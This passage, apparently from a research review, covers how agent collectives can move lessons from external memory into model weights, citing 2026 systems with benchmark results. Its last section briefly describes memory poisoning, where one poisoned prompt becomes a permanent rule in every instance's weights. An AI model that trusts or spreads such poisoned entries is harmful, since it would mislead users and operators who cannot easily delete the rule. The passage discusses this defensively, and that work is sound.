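That is a big "if", since the original experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters. The claim about new concepts is also still a conjecture. A server is efficient partly because it can process many requests together through one set of weights. If each instance in a collective changed its own weights, the server would lose this advantage and the instances would drift apart. A developer can avoid both problems by training offline and giving every instance the same version, so the economic case for weights at scale supports shared updates more than learning within each session.

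Dorovatas and colleagues argue for combining weight updates with external memory. In-context learning adapts quickly from a few examples, but long contexts take a lot of compute and are less reliable, and retrieval is sensitive to wording and noise. A model with frozen weights also can't adapt to a fundamental change in its tasks. Constant weight updates need careful tuning each time and cause forgetting, and separately trained adapters are hard to merge. They conclude that a long-term memory should absorb new experience immediately and that the core model should change only occasionally, which they expect to reduce forgetting.

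This seems the most convincing position for a collective, although rare updates still have to carry all the lessons that frequent ones would have. Rare updates help because the developer has time to check the lessons and can train on many together, mixed with older material. GPT-J's better tolerance of batched edits supports this. The position paper offers no experiment, and *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (Ai, 2026) still lists procedures that mix the two kinds of update as a subject for future research.

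### Moving a lesson from the store into the weights

The model for this combination is complementary learning systems theory, which James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly set out in 1995. They started from catastrophic forgetting in neural networks. In one simulation, a small network already trained on several birds and fish had to learn about the penguin, a bird that swims but can't fly. It learned quickly when trained on the penguin alone but lost some of what it had learned about the other animals, whereas mixing the penguin in with the other examples made learning slower but avoided that loss.

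The theory holds that the brain solves this problem through replay, in which the hippocampus repeatedly presents a stored experience to the slower-learning neocortex, often during sleep. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026) likens current memory systems for language models to a sophisticated hippocampus without a neocortex. Its system, CLAM, keeps a buffer of episodes and uses a second network to turn each session into an adapter in a single pass, so the transfer to weights need not always be slow.

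For a collective, the procedure could work like this:

1. An instance writes a lesson to the store at once, with a link to the trajectory behind it.
2. The store counts how often other instances retrieve the entry and how often they then succeed.
3. A program or person checks the entry, by repeating some tasks with and without it and looking for confirmation from instances that hadn't read it.
4. The developer trains the model on lessons that are in frequent use and have stayed true, in one batch with older material.
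5. The developer tests the new checkpoint without the entries. Where it succeeds, the entry leaves the live store and goes into an archive.

In the calendar case, the lesson would probably be split between the two channels. The field name `guests` should stay in the store because the service might rename the field again. The habit of reading an event back after creating it is a much better candidate for training because it applies to many tools and is unlikely to go out of date.

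The store can also help training. GRPO learns nothing from a task when every attempt fails, but a relevant entry in the context may produce some successes to learn from. *SkillScaffold* (2026) uses stored skills this way, and adding selected skills raised the success rate by 21.1 points on tasks where every unaided attempt had failed. A model that would never have tried the name `guests` could thus learn it from a note.

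*SkillScaffold* then tested whether the model still needed the skills. The researchers ran later checkpoints, without any skill text, on tasks where skills had helped early in training. Success without skills had risen by 29.6 points on ALFWorld and 65.0 on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. The researchers had chosen training tasks that the model needed help with, so the gains on new tasks may well be smaller.

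Systems differ in how they retire entries. *SKILL0* (2026) provides skills during training and withdraws them on a fixed schedule. *SKILLC* (2026) compares success with and without each group of skills and retires the group when the gap closes. This suits a collective better than a fixed schedule, because the model absorbs some lessons much sooner than others. *SIRI* (2026) trains only on attempts where using a skill improved the result, and discards the whole collection at the end. Discarding everything is sensible for a fixed set of tasks, but not for a collective that keeps meeting new ones.

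### Two systems that combine the channels

Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Layer Agentic Memory with Fast Write Routing and Slow Consolidation*, built a system that follows most of this procedure for facts. As each fact arrives, a small program decides whether to store it. The program learns to estimate

value of storing = accuracy with the fact stored − accuracy without it − λ

where λ is a penalty for taking up space, and stores the fact if the value is positive. A 1.7-billion-parameter model handles the easy decisions and passes the rest to one with 8 billion. Later, the researchers fine-tune the model on stored facts, and the system removes an entry only if the trained model can answer questions about it without retrieval.

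They tested this on 300 simulated streams of conversation, each with 100 facts and questions about them.

| | Share of facts stored | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, no store | 0% | 38.0% |
| Before training, selective store | 64.8% | 84.0% |
| Before training, everything stored | 100% | 87.8% |
| After training, no store | 0% | 69.2% |
| After training, selective store | 32.1% | 89.8% |
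| After training, everything stored | 100% | 92.3% |

Training halved the number of facts the system stored, and accuracy still rose. The program uses the model's internal states to decide what to store, so after training it skipped more of the facts that the model could now supply without the store. But even the trained model did far better with a store than without one.

The training also did damage. Li and colleagues tracked 30,203 facts, of which the model could answer 7,099 by itself before training. It lost 1,752 of those, about a quarter, and gained 10,683 others. It also gave wrong answers for another 7,939 facts where it had previously refused to answer. The researchers describe the tracked facts as held out. If that means the training data left them out, part of the gain must come from better guessing, which would also explain why the model stopped refusing.

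Gao, Song and colleagues (2026) did something similar with procedures in *Experience Funnel*. A language model uses a batch of trajectories to propose changes to written advice, and the system accepts a change only if it improves results on separate tasks. A larger model that is given the advice then teaches a smaller model that isn't. Training focuses on examples where the advice improved the outcome and, within those, on the tokens whose probabilities the advice changed most.

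Training raised the small model's accuracy on a question-answering benchmark from 58.1% to 61.3% without the text, and adding the text brought it to 62.4%. The text had added 2.1 points before training but added only 1.1 after, as one would expect if the model had learned part of the advice in training. Checking proposed changes to the text and selecting training examples both seem to have mattered. The system rejected three of five proposed changes, and after two rounds of training, accuracy was 63.0% with selected examples and 58.9% with all of them.

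These differences are small, and most come from single runs. The full system scores 62.4% in the main comparison and 63.6% in the test of its components, so a gap of one point may mean little. Two results are still concerning. When Gao and colleagues cut the text down to the advice that the trained model supposedly still needed, accuracy fell back to 61.3%, the same as with no text. When the teacher was the same size as the student, teaching from the text lowered accuracy to 57.6%. A collective may therefore need a stronger model to turn its notes into training material.

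### How a transfer can go wrong

The worst case is training the weights on a bad memory entry. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* warns that summaries often drop dates and sources, so one poisoned prompt can become a permanent rule that the agent trusts. The rule may cause no harm for weeks or months, and by then every instance may have it in its weights, where an operator can't simply delete it. Counting how often instances use an entry offers little protection, because they may only be copying one another, so each entry needs a separate check and a link to the original evidence before it is used for training.

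Training can also make instances less likely to search the store, because a model may start giving wrong answers to questions it once refused. This happened with 7,939 facts in Li and colleagues' test, and those errors may be more harmful than the 1,752 facts the model forgot.

Repeating the cycle is also risky. The October paper cites work in which extracting experience and feeding it back helped in one round but led to progressive collapse over many. The notes that Zhang and colleagues studied declined in much the same way as they were repeatedly rewritten. A model trained on such notes would learn lessons without the conditions under which they apply. The developer should train on the original trajectories where possible and use the notes mainly to find them.

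Some lessons will go out of date after training. The operator can then put a correction in the store, but the instances have to follow it instead of the habit in their weights, and agents often failed to do this when the calendar service renamed its field. The October paper suggests turning such knowledge back into explicit text, correcting it there and training again. It compares this to reconsolidation, in which recalling a memory makes it changeable for a while. Neural networks have no equivalent, so the developer has to notice the failure and start the process.

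An archive of retired entries protects the collective's lessons if an update fails. Suppose the developer trains 500 lessons into the weights, deletes their entries from the store and then has to restore the previous checkpoint. Neither the older weights nor the store contains those lessons, so the collective loses them all unless someone archived the entries. The archive is also useful when the operator moves to a different model, which won't have learned the lessons trained into the old one.
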